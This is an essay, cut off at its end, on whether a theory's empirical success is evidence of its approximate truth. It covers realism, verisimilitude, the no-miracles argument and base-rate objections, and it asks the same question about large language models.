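# Success across many applications as evidence of approximate truth in science and in AI

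## Empirical success, scientific realism and approximate truth

In the philosophy of science, the inference from success to truth takes a theory's record of correct predictions and working applications as evidence that the theory is at least approximately true. For two centuries Newton's mechanics gave astronomers and engineers correct answers about planets, tides and machines, and most physicists took it to be true. Relativity and quantum theory then replaced it, which leaves open whether its success was a sign that Newton had got something right about the world or only that his equations were useful. The same question now comes up about AI. Large language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, but they also write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Does such broad success show that a model contains a roughly accurate representation of the things it deals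 with?

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation. The input to a network (a sentence, a photograph, the past positions of a planet) enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and puts each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The new list of numbers is the input to the next layer, which does the same with different weights. The numbers from the last layer are the output, for example a probability for each possible next word. A large network has billions of weights, which start out random and are adjusted by training. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes one number for the size of the error. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which to change each weight to shrink the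 error, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, the network gives good outputs on the training examples and often on new ones too. The error depends only on the output, so training does not directly push the network to be right about anything else. The finished weights are also not a list of claims that someone could mark true or false, as one could with a theory in a textbook. Philosophers developed the inference from success to truth for textbook theories, and the terms below come from that work.

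### Realism and its rivals

Empirical success is a record of correct predictions and working applications. In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Alan Musgrave uses the term for a theory's true predictions about observable things, together with the technology that often depends on them. He distinguishes total success, where every such prediction is true, from partial success, where some are true and some are false. The distinction matters because total success is at best very rare. Newton's mechanics, though very successful, predicts a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury.

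The inference is contentious because theories make claims about things no one can observe. In this debate, "observable" means perceivable under good conditions with the unaided human senses, so a planet is observable but a proton is not, even though instruments can detect it. Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the view into three parts: the world that science investigates does not depend on anyone's mind; statements about electrons and genes mean what they seem to mean, and are true or false; and the best theories give us knowledge of that world, including its unobservable parts. Realists restrict their claim to mature, well-tested theories, preferably ones that have correctly predicted things they were not built to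 fit. Lyons (2015), in *Scientific Realism*, describes the standard realist claim as an empirical hypothesis about theories, which means that evidence could count against it. The main argument for realism is the no-miracles argument, according to which the success of such theories would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true.

Instrumentalism, the opposing view, holds that theories are tools for predicting and organising observations. It is as old as modern science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Bellarmine was willing to treat Copernicus's moving Earth as a useful device for calculating where the planets appear, while Galileo held that the planets really do go round the Sun. Traditional instrumentalism is a view about meaning, on which a sentence about electrons, taken literally, is neither true nor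 false. Some twentieth-century empiricists tried to give such sentences a meaning by tying them to observations, so that "electron" might stand for a white streak in a cloud chamber. Nobody solved the problems this project ran into, and realism gained ground as the project declined.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen revived the opposition to realism in 1980 by dropping the theory of meaning. His constructive empiricism agrees with realism that sentences about electrons are literally true or false, but holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about all actual observable events, past and future, whether or not anybody records them. A scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* notes that this is a doctrine about the aim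 of science, so an individual who also believes in electrons is not being irrational.

In one of van Fraassen's examples, someone hears scratching in the wall at night, finds the cheese gone, and concludes that there is a mouse. Because a mouse is observable, a theory of the mouse that is right about everything observable is true, so the constructive empiricist and the realist believe the same thing. A theory of electrons could be right about everything observable, and so empirically adequate, without being true. The two sides then believe different things, and no observation can favour one belief over the other. Realists reply that belief in empirical adequacy already goes far beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever have all the measurements, so one may as well go on to truth. Van Fraassen answers that epistemology contains no principle that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for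 a lamb". That seems fair, but it shows only that stopping at adequacy is permissible. To show that stopping there is a mistake, the realist needs a positive argument that success points to truth.

### Why realists claim approximate truth

The claim that our best scientific theories are strictly true is hard to defend, because scientists deliberately leave some things out of their theories and distort others to make the mathematics manageable. The ideal gas law, pV = RT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of gas and treats the molecules as points that do not attract one another. In 1873 van der Waals corrected it to (p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, where a accounts for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up, and physicists have corrected that equation since. Ilkka Niiniluoto's *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress* uses this sequence as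 an example of progress from one false theory to a better false theory. History gives a second reason for caution, because physicists were once as confident that Newton's mechanics was true as they now are about its successors.

So realists need to be able to call one falsehood closer to the truth than another, as everybody does in easy cases. The solar system has eight planets, so the claims that it has nine and that it has nine billion are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. Closeness to the truth is different from probability. An astronomer who has counted the planets gives "there are nine" a probability of almost zero but can still call it close to the truth. "There are either eight planets or some other number" is certain to be true but uninformative. Closeness to the whole truth, which Popper called verisimilitude, depends on how much a theory gets right as well as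 on how well it avoids error.

### Popper's definition and the Tichý–Miller proof

Karl Popper held that science advances by refuting its own theories, so he especially needed a notion of closeness to the truth. If every theory is eventually refuted, and no refuted theory is closer to the truth than another, then science makes no progress toward the truth. In 1963 he proposed a definition that uses only logic and truth. It divides a theory's consequences, the sentences that follow logically from it, into true and false ones. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if every true consequence of A is also a consequence of B, every false consequence of B is also a consequence of A, and the two theories differ in their true or false consequences.

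In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can stand in this relation to another false theory. The proof here follows *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022). Suppose A and B are both false, and B implies a truth t that A does not. Since B is false, it also implies some falsehood f. It therefore implies the sentence "f and t", which is false because f is false. A does not imply that sentence, because anything that implies "f and t" implies t, so B also implies a falsehood that A does not.

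Suppose instead that B improves on A by avoiding a falsehood g that A implies. Let f again be any falsehood that B implies. The sentence "if f then g" is true, because in standard logic a conditional with a false first part is true. A implies this sentence because A implies g. B cannot imply it, because B implies f and would then also imply g. So A implies a truth that B does not, and B does not count as an improvement on A in either case.

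Popper's definition cannot compare "there are nine planets" with "there are nine planets, and the Earth is the third from the Sun". The second repeats the error of the first and adds something correct, so anyone would prefer it. But the whole conjunction is a false consequence of the second theory and not of the first. This extra falsehood only joins the old mistake to a new truth, yet it is counted as another mistake. Popper also tried counting only true consequences. This fails too, because it always ranks a logically stronger false theory above a weaker one, so "there are nine planets, all of green cheese" comes out closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

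### Counting errors

Tichý's own solution was to measure a theory's distance from the truth instead of counting its consequences. His example is a toy language with three weather conditions, hot, rainy and windy. Each either holds or fails, which gives eight possible kinds of weather. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the distance of any other possibility from the truth is the number of conditions on which it differs. "Cold, rainy and windy" is then at distance 1, "cold, dry and windy" at distance 2, and "cold, dry and still" at distance 3. Most people would rank them in the same order.

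A claim that leaves some matters open covers several possibilities, and it can be scored by the average of their distances from the truth. "Hot and rainy" covers a windy case at distance 0 and a still case at distance 1, so it scores 0.5. A tautology such as "it is hot or it is not" covers all eight cases and scores 1.5. The false claim "hot, rainy and still" scores 1, so a detailed false claim can be closer to the truth than a tautology. Popper's definition could never give that result, which fallibilists who admire Newton need.

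Philosophers disagree about how to extend distances from single possibilities to whole claims. Averaging the distances gives "hot or dry" a worse score than "hot, dry or windy" (1.5 against about 1.43), even though both are true and the first is more informative. Niiniluoto prefers to combine the distance of the nearest possibility with the sum of all the distances. This avoids that problem, but it counts "cold, dry and still" as closer to the truth than "cold and dry", even though "still" is another mistake. The critics Schurz and Weingartner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), see no objective way to choose among such rules.

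### Miller's objection

Miller raised a deeper problem, which affects even the single possibilities, where counting errors had seemed safe. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Someone who speaks only of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan weather can still describe all eight possibilities fully. The true state, hot, rainy and windy, becomes "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". But ranking the three false forecasts by their number of errors now gives the reverse order.

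| Forecast | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | The same forecast in Miller's words | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

There is no logical reason to prefer our vocabulary to Miller's. His words look like artificial compounds to us, but someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and to that person "rainy" would look like the compound. If closeness to the truth depends on the choice of vocabulary, then the statement that Newton's theory was close to the truth may be partly a statement about our words.

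Graham Oddie and his co-author consider two replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness. The first is that only some predicates pick out real features of the world, and only those count when measuring distance from the truth. Rain has effects, such as filling gutters, but it is hard to name any effect of Minnesotan weather as such. On this reply, however, one must know which features are real before judging how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose a forecaster learns only that it is raining. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" is then closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the truth turns out to be. In Miller's vocabulary, it may not be. Oddie suggests that evidence can also bear on which features are real, for instance by showing which ones enter into causal relations.

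The second reply, which goes back to Tichý, is that Miller's translations fail. In the ordinary vocabulary, the truth and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one basic condition. Their supposed translations differ in all three. If a possibility is partly defined by its place among the other possibilities, then at least one of the two translations expresses something different from the original. This removes the contradiction, but it means that two teams of meteorologists could live through the same weather, reason equally well, and end up one close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common scale on which to compare them. Oddie concedes that the realist can avoid this only by returning to the first reply and holding that some vocabularies are better than others.

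Niiniluoto is less troubled by relativity. On his account, the target of inquiry is always the complete truth that a chosen conceptual framework can express. People choose the framework, and the world then determines which of its sentences are true. To compare two theories, one treats them as rival answers to the same problem and translates both into a framework rich enough to express either. This works well for the two gas laws, which concern the same pressures and volumes, but it does not by itself resolve Miller's example. If one pools the two weather vocabularies and counts errors over all five words, each of the three forecasts in the table has three errors. On Niiniluoto's view, the problem at hand would have to determine which words matter. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know about rain.

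One theory can still be closer to the truth than another with respect to a given set of quantities. In much of physics this may be all a realist needs, since nobody proposes to replace mass and distance with artificial combinations of the two. But the choice of quantities is not always so clear. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and the predictions don't determine which set is right for counting errors.

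### Doing without a definition

Many realists have responded to these problems by setting the formal project aside. Stathis Psillos, a leading defender of realism, holds that the intuitive notion of approximate truth is clear enough to use so long as it leads to no paradoxes. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper himself reacted to the theorem by saying that nobody needed a precise definition, a reply the article describes as disappointing. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) argues that an informal comparative notion is worth having even if no measure ever works, because the history of science makes little sense without it. In practice, realists usually point to limiting cases. The equations of relativity approach Newton's as speeds become small compared with that of light, so in a definite sense Newton was nearly right about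 slow-moving objects.

The philosopher Larry Laudan, realism's best-known historical critic, called talk of verisimilitude "so much mumbo jumbo". His more damaging point is that realists who explain a theory's success by its approximate truth have to show that approximately true theories tend to be successful. This is trivial for true theories, since true premises have only true consequences. But as Musgrave, himself a realist, points out, a theory that is close to the truth has false consequences as well as true ones, and nothing guarantees that the predictions people care about are among the true ones. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "hot, dry and still" contains two, but a person who uses the forecast only to decide whether to wear a warm coat will do better with the second.

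Niiniluoto maintains that a theory close to the truth will probably be approximately successful, and he has a formal measure of closeness with which to argue for this. A realist who relies on an intuitive notion of closeness lacks this means of proving the link and has to support it case by case, by showing how a particular theory's errors stay small in its predictions. This is a routine calculation for Newton's mechanics at low speeds, but it is far from clear what the calculation would be for a theory whose basic entities turn out not to exist.

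Musgrave drops the notion of closeness to the truth and speaks instead of true parts. "All swans are white" is false because of the black swans of Australia, but it implies "all European swans are white", and the truth of that part explains why the generalisation has served European birdwatchers so well. Similarly, he takes calling "John is six feet tall" approximately true to mean that "John is six feet tall, give or take an inch" is true. The margin has to be explicit, or the proposal is empty. Niiniluoto makes this objection to a similar idea of Alexander Bird's, arguing that if "approximately" is loose enough, a series of theories that gets steadily worse can yield a series of true statements. Musgrave's account is clear and needs no measure of distance when the margin or the domain is stated. But as he observes, we typically learn where a theory holds from its successor. Birdwatchers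 learned to add "European" after somebody had seen a black swan, and no one yet knows which restriction to add to a theory still in use.

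## The no-miracles argument and rival explanations of success

Realists start from predictions that seem too good to be luck. In the early nineteenth century, physicists developed a theory that light consists of waves in an invisible medium, the aether. The theory predicted that a small opaque disc lit from a single point would cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, and experiment shows that it does. John Worrall, in *The No Miracles Intuition and the No Miracles Argument*, asks how a theory could get this right unless its account of what lies behind the phenomena were at least roughly correct. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that explaining such successes as luck would "attribute an inadmissible role to chance".

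Many correct results are much less impressive. Musgrave imagines a scientist who measures two quantities, P and Q, and finds that P is 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1. She draws a straight line through the two points, with the formula P = 7Q + 3. The formula fits both measurements, but only because she used them to find it. If she then measured P at Q = 2 and got 17, the formula would have a novel success, meaning a correct prediction of something she had not built it to fit.

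### The argument about a single theory

In 1963 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart used this line of thought against instrumentalism. He argued that someone who trusts a theory's predictions without believing the theory has to accept that many unconnected phenomena just happen to turn out as if it were true. Smart called this a "cosmic coincidence" that the realist does not need. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, similarly asked why calculations that mention electrons, curved space-time and DNA give the right answers if none of these things exists. The argument's name comes from another of his 1975 writings, in which he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". According to Bastianelli, in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, Putnam still defended the argument in a 2012 paper.

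For a single theory T, the argument runs:

1. T has a record of correct predictions, including novel ones.
2. If T is approximately true, such a record is to be expected.
3. No other available explanation accounts for the record as well.
4. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact, if that explanation is good enough.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that T is approximately true.

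Premise 2 is open to doubt, because a theory can be close to the truth and still make wrong predictions. But most of the debate has been about rival explanations of success and about premise 4, a rule that philosophers call inference to the best explanation. People use this rule all the time. In van Fraassen's example, a householder hears scratching, notices that cheese is missing, and infers that there is a mouse.

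The rule does not guarantee a true conclusion, because even the best explanation that anyone has thought of may be false. If Martians had put marine fossils on mountain tops to surprise us, that would explain why the fossils are there, but, as Musgrave observes, it isn't what happened. Musgrave therefore concludes only that it is reasonable to believe the best explanation, at least tentatively. A reasonable belief can be false, so the householder made no mistake in reasoning if the noise came from a loose pipe. With the rule written out as a premise, the conclusion follows by ordinary logic, and an opponent has to say which premise is false. Van Fraassen accepts the inference to the mouse but would reject premise 4 for electrons.

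### The argument about scientific method

Richard Boyd and Stathis Psillos apply the same reasoning to science as a whole. Scientists rely on theories they already accept when they design tests, calibrate instruments and judge new ideas. Worrall gives two examples. Physicists believe that all electrons have the same charge, so in principle a single experiment can fix its value. Biologists know that plumage can vary with sex, age and region, so they check whether all ravens are black by looking at males and females, young and old, from different places.

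Putnam takes a further example from Boyd. Physicists who want to replace a theory usually look for a successor whose equations approach the old ones under certain conditions, as relativity's approach Newton's. Finding such a successor is often the hardest way to keep the old theory's correct predictions, yet the general strategy of keeping earlier laws has led to discoveries such as Neptune and the positron. It makes sense that this strategy helps if the old laws are approximately true, but it is hard to see why it would if they are only devices for prediction.

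Psillos sets out the general argument in a chapter of *Explanation, Prediction, and Confirmation* (Dieks, Gonzalez and colleagues 2011). Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Scientists' methods depend on background theories.
2. These methods keep leading to correct predictions and successful experiments.
3. The best explanation is that the background theories are approximately true.
4. Scientists typically arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation.
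5. So inference to the best explanation is reliable: it tends to lead to approximately true theories.

Worrall doubts that science has a general method whose success rate could be measured. When Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, some astronomers suggested that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was disturbing it. Nobody found Vulcan, but the idea was well worth testing, so it seems wrong to call it a failure of scientific method. The method fails often if we count every idea scientists try. If we count only the theories they end up accepting, success is guaranteed, because they accept a theory only after it has predicted well. Worrall also points out that step 3 supports the wrong theories. It credits the background theories that scientists relied on, but it was the new theories that made the striking predictions that impressed us.

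Busch (2008), in *No new miracles, same old tricks*, argues that Psillos's argument works only if the argument about single theories does, and so is no better supported than that argument. Psillos replies that Busch confuses a theory's reliability in giving correct predictions with a method's reliability in leading to true conclusions. That distinction is real, but it does not remove Worrall's difficulty about which theories to count.

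### The charge of circularity

Arthur Fine and Larry Laudan raised a more famous objection to Psillos's argument, which is that it assumes what is in dispute. Psillos infers the best explanation of scientists' success and concludes that inferring the best explanation is reliable, but people who doubt realism doubt this kind of inference.

Psillos answers by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and he agrees that such an argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Psillos admits that his argument is rule-circular but thinks this is harmless, because our most basic rules have no other defence. Modus ponens, for example, lets us infer "the streets are wet" from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and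 "it is raining", and any argument for modus ponens has to use it somewhere. Similarly, nobody can check whether memory is reliable without remembering the results of the check.

One worry is that terrible rules could also be used to defend themselves. Igor Douven's example is inference to the worst explanation. Suppose that scientific theories are mostly failures and that scientists arrived at them by this rule. The worst explanation of their failure is that the rule is reliable, so the rule tells us to infer that it is reliable. Psillos responds that we may use a rule in its own defence only if we have no specific reason to doubt it, and there are plenty of reasons to doubt this one. He accepts that his argument will not convert a committed sceptic.

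Worrall thinks the distinction between the two kinds of circularity is empty because anyone can turn one into the other. If an argument has its conclusion C among its premises, we can delete that premise and add a rule that lets us infer "X and C" from any statement X. The argument is then only rule-circular, but it's no better than before.

The comparison with modus ponens also seems too weak for Psillos's purpose. Nobody can reason for long without modus ponens or memory, but van Fraassen can do physics well without inferring that unobservable things exist. A rule-circular defence may reassure people who already make such inferences, but it gives him no reason to make them.

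### Truth or empirical adequacy

The argument about a single theory avoids this circularity because its conclusion is about light or electrons, not about a rule of inference. It still assumes that no other explanation of success is as good as truth. The simplest rival explanation is that the theory is merely empirically adequate.

Musgrave replies that empirical adequacy doesn't explain a theory's success at all, since calling a theory empirically adequate just means that observable things happen as if it were true. Saying that everything is as if it were raining doesn't explain why the streets are wet, as rain itself would. His objection is slightly too strong if we want to explain a theory's record so far, because empirical adequacy also covers tests that nobody has run. But it then explains the record only in the way that "all ravens are black" explains why this raven is black, and most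 people who ask why a theory works want a fuller explanation.

P. Kyle Stanford offers a subtler explanation of the success of Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at rest in the centre. He suggests that such a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Musgrave objects that the explanation lies in the details of the better theory. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's theory, this happens because the Earth overtakes them on its yearly orbit of the Sun. Ptolemy had each planet move on a small circle, called an epicycle, which was carried around the Earth, and he gave the epicycles of these three planets a period of one year. His predictions came out right because that period matched the period of the Earth's real motion around the Sun. This is missing from Stanford's explanation,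 which is only that Ptolemy's predictions resembled those of some true theory.

Van Fraassen can still answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that if realists accept some regularities as brute facts, we can accept the observable ones that way too. Musgrave concedes that no observation could show that the realist's extra claims are correct, because "as if" rivals are designed to fit the same observations. But he thinks explanatory merit can still be a reason to prefer one theory to another when evidence can't decide between them. In the nineteenth century, Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world in 4004 BC just as if the geologists' history of fossils were true. Geologists rejected this proposal even though no geological evidence could refute it.

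Worrall sides with van Fraassen on this point. In a joke of Molière's, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Worrall says that adding truth to empirical adequacy is like adding that God gave opium this power, because it gives the explanation extra content that nobody can test. An antirealist can also answer the argument about method by saying that scientists' methods work because the background theories are empirically adequate. Psillos still prefers truth as the explanation but admits that neither side has made much progress in persuading the other.

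### Theories as survivors

In 1980 van Fraassen also proposed that selection explains the success of science. A Darwinian can explain why mice run from cats without supposing that mice understand cats, because the mice that didn't run left no descendants. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories we have now are bound to be successful, whether or not they are true.

Jarrett Leplin replied with an analogy from tennis. Wimbledon's tough qualifying rounds explain why the final has great players in it, but to explain why these two people play so well, we would have to look at their talent and training. Philip Kitcher made a similar complaint from biology, where Darwinians also want to know which features of an organism help it survive. On this view, selection explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds.

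Boyce, in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, defends van Fraassen by denying that the further question needs an answer. In Boyce's example, a company offers to find you a psychic. You pick a three-digit number at random, and a woman called Clara correctly tells you what it is. You then learn that 100,000 people submitted guesses and that a computer chose Clara at random from those who were right. Since there are 1,000 possible numbers, about 100 people would be right by luck alone. It is a coincidence that Clara was one of them, but the coincidence needs no further explanation, and you have no good reason to think she is psychic.

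Boyce accepts that Clara's success counts in her favour. Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 people is a real psychic. Before the guessing, Clara's chance of being the psychic is 1 in 100,000. Once the computer has chosen her, it is about 1 in 100. But you could have worked out before hearing any name that whoever the computer chose would have about a 1 in 100 chance of being psychic. Learning that it was Clara does not raise that figure. Boyce argues that, likewise, learning which theory passed the tests gives us no new reason to think that the tests select true theories.

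This is a good reply to Leplin, but the analogy has a weak point. Clara's success is unsurprising because so many people actually guessed, whereas scientists often have only a few theories to choose from. Boyce answers that many other theories may fit the observations equally well. But nobody has made guesses using theories that nobody has thought of, so those theories don't help explain why one of the few that scientists did propose turned out to be right.

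Continued success is also harder to explain by selection. If you pick a second number and Clara gets that right too, luck looks like a much worse explanation, because only about one lucky guesser in a thousand would manage it. James Robert Brown made this point about science, arguing that the theories scientists adopt go on to make correct novel predictions more often than chance would allow, whereas most species would not survive a radical change of environment.

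Boyce first points out that we should also count the failures, since many theories have made false novel predictions. If the success rate is still too high to be due to chance, the antirealist can say that testing favours empirically adequate theories, which will tend to pass new tests. Similarly, a club that admits only rich people will contain an unusual number of lottery winners, even though being rich does not explain why anyone won. This reply could work, but it relies on empirical adequacy as well as selection.

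Boyce concludes that if selection can explain why scientists are so good at choosing successful theories, antirealists do not also have to explain the success of each theory. Boyce therefore wants realists to drop the argument about single theories and argue about how scientists choose theories. Worrall gives nearly the opposite advice, since he thinks only the success of particular theories supports realism.

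### Realism as a scientific hypothesis

Putnam, Boyd and, at first, Psillos presented realism as something like a scientific hypothesis that explains the success of science. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, evaluates it as such a hypothesis and argues that scientists would not accept it, because they usually reject explanations that neither make new predictions nor unify facts that had seemed unrelated.

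One of his examples is the biologist Hans Driesch, who found around 1900 that a sea urchin embryo cut in half at a very early stage could grow into two complete, smaller urchins. Driesch thought no machine could do this, so he proposed that a non-physical factor, an "entelechy", guides each organism's development. This explained the result, but it predicted nothing further, and each species needed its own entelechy. Most of his colleagues rejected it, although they had no full explanation of their own. Astronomers similarly proposed the planet Neptune to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus. But their hypothesis predicted where the planet would be, and they accepted it when they saw the planet through a telescope.

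Frost-Arnold thinks that realism is more like the entelechy. Physicists get no new predictions by adding "and this theory is approximately true" to quantum electrodynamics, their theory of light and electrons. The plain generalisation that mature theories make correct predictions already leads us to expect that good theories will go on succeeding in new applications, which a realist might offer as a prediction of realism. The generalisation also covers the successes of both physics and biology, so realism does not unify them any further.

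Suppose realists hold that most successful theories are approximately true, and that most approximately true theories stay in place once scientists have found them. It does not follow that scientists will rarely replace a successful theory with a radically different one, so this reasoning does not give realism a prediction about history. Frost-Arnold points out that one cannot chain two claims about "most" in this way. For example, most professors are over 30, and most people over 30 are not professors, but it does not follow that most professors are not professors.

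He objects to the argument about science as a whole, and his objection works only against realists who think philosophers should use only the methods of science. A realist can escape it by giving up that restriction, as Musgrave in effect does when he lets explanation count without new evidence. The objection does not apply to the inferences that scientists themselves make. When physicists infer general relativity from the bending of light and the orbit of Mercury, they are explaining those phenomena, and the theory makes many new predictions.

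Devitt (2020), in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism*, distinguishes two arguments for realism. He endorses the argument that realism best explains the phenomena we observe, which he credits to Smart and several others. He has doubts about the no-miracles argument, which holds that realism explains the success of theories. Devitt's preferred argument avoids Frost-Arnold's objection, but van Fraassen could still resist it by accepting physicists' explanations of the phenomena only as empirically adequate.

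### Worrall's modest version

Worrall agrees that realism is not a scientific explanation of anything, because nobody can test it independently of the successes it is meant to explain. He concludes that realists should stop looking for a formal argument and rely on the intuition that the bright spot produces. He applies this intuition to one theory at a time, and only if nobody adjusted the theory to fit the result, the theory accounts for everything its rivals got right, and it has a certain simplicity or unity. A realist can then believe in general relativity because of Mercury's orbit, and in photons because of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. She need not believe every theory that scientists currently accept, or even the best one in each field.

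This position avoids the circularity charge, since Worrall does not try to prove that any rule of inference is reliable. It also avoids the problem of measuring the success of science in general. In return, he claims only that the intuition makes realism the default position until somebody gives a good reason against it. That seems a fair description of how most people react to the bright spot. However, the feeling that luck could not produce such a success is partly a judgement about probability, and if there are enough false theories, some will succeed by luck.

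## Base rates and what success alone can show

If scientists have tried a thousand false theories and each had a 5% chance of predicting well, about fifty will have predicted well. If only a few theories were true, most of the successful ones would then be false. The base rate is the share of approximately true theories in the population a theory comes from. In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, Howson (2013) defends his objection, first published in 2000, that the no-miracles argument is fallacious because it ignores the base rate.

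### Bayes' theorem and the missing number

The objection uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable a hypothesis is once some evidence has come in. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true (or just "true", for short) and S that it is successful. P(T) is the probability that the theory is true before we learn whether it succeeds. P(S|T) is the probability that it succeeds if it is true, and P(S|not-T) is the probability that it succeeds if it is false. Then:

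P(T|S) = P(S|T) × P(T) / [P(S|T) × P(T) + P(S|not-T) × P(not-T)]

If we pick a theory at random, the prior probability that it is true, P(T), is the base rate of true theories. The posterior, P(T|S), is the probability that it is true given that it is successful. This equals the share of theories that are both true and successful, divided by the share that are successful for whatever reason. It is therefore the fraction of successful theories that are true.

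Realists argue that successful theories are probably true because true theories usually succeed and false ones seldom do. But by Bayes' theorem, the conclusion also depends on P(T), the prior probability that a theory is true. If P(T) is small enough, both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate this with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them is ill. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill, though many people, including doctors, would guess 95%.

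The test is still useful, because a positive result raises the probability of illness about twentyfold. A hospital could then give a better, more expensive test to the 51 people who tested positive instead of all 1,000. Success may likewise make a theory much more likely to be true than it was before and still leave it improbable. But scientists, unlike the hospital, have no better test to give next. Magnus and Callender point out that a patient who has the disease will eventually develop symptoms, while nothing similar eventually reveals that a theory is true.

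Psillos replied that we can sometimes safely ignore base rates. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck 2023) examines his reply, which uses an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that she is right is about 41%, because there are so many green cabs to mistake for blue ones, but most people think it is 80%.

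Psillos suggests that a witness who knows blue cabs are rare will say "blue" only when she is quite sure, and that scientists may be similarly careful about calling a theory true. Dyck agrees that such care would reduce false positives, but it may not reduce them enough. If only 1% of false theories pass and 1 theory in 1,000 is true, a theory that passes has only about a 9% chance of being true. Psillos also argues that a low base rate is irrelevant because truth explains success and falsity doesn't. Dyck answers that being ill explains a positive test and being healthy doesn't, yet telling everyone who tests positive that they are ill would be a bad mistake. This seems right, because an explanation can be the only good one available for a single case and still be wrong in most cases of that kind.

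Realists therefore have to address the base rate, and Magnus and Callender think this creates a dilemma. If realists have an independent way of knowing that many current theories are true, they don't need the no-miracles argument. If they have no such way, assuming a high base rate takes for granted what their opponents deny.

### Why the pessimist has the same problem

The pessimistic meta-induction is the argument that we should doubt present successful theories because past successful theories turned out to be false. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that this inference is also faulty. Suppose, for example, that 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and all of them succeed, while 980 are false and 49 of those succeed. A successful theory then has a probability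 of 20/69, or about 0.29, of being true. Most successful theories in this example are false, even though success is a good test that picks out every true theory and rejects 95% of the false ones.

Laudan estimated that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose central terms do not. If we count the first kind as true and the second as false, the same test, which every true theory and 5% of false ones pass, would produce this ratio if there were 120 false theories for each true one. So even if Laudan's estimate is correct, it does not show that success is a poor guide to truth, because true theories may just have been rare.

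A realist can then say that scientists' methods have improved and that true theories are now more common. Magnus and Callender note that to rule this out, the pessimist would have to show that the share of true theories is about the same now as in the past. But the realist hasn't shown that it has risen. Lewis thought that history could settle the matter only through a survey of both successful and unsuccessful theories, which nobody has carried out. Saatsi (2005) rejects the charge of fallacy in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, arguing that Lewis overlooks the purpose of the pessimist's argument and that realists still need to attack its premises.

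Dyck observes that Lewis's defence also creates a problem for realists. It explains the success of many past theories by the large number of false theories scientists tried, without appealing to truth. Realists who accept this explanation for old theories can't easily insist that only truth could explain the success of new ones.

### Estimating the base rate from success rates

We may be able to escape Magnus and Callender's dilemma because we can observe how many theories succeed, and that number is connected to how many are true, which we cannot observe. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann used this connection in 2018 to repair the no-miracles argument, starting from the record of a whole field of research rather than from one successful theory. Nyström (2025) defends their approach in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*

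Let b be the base rate, t the success rate of true theories, f the success rate of false theories, and r the success rate of all the theories in the field. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so:

r = t × b + f × (1 − b)

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = b × (t − f), and therefore:

b = (r − f) / (t − f)

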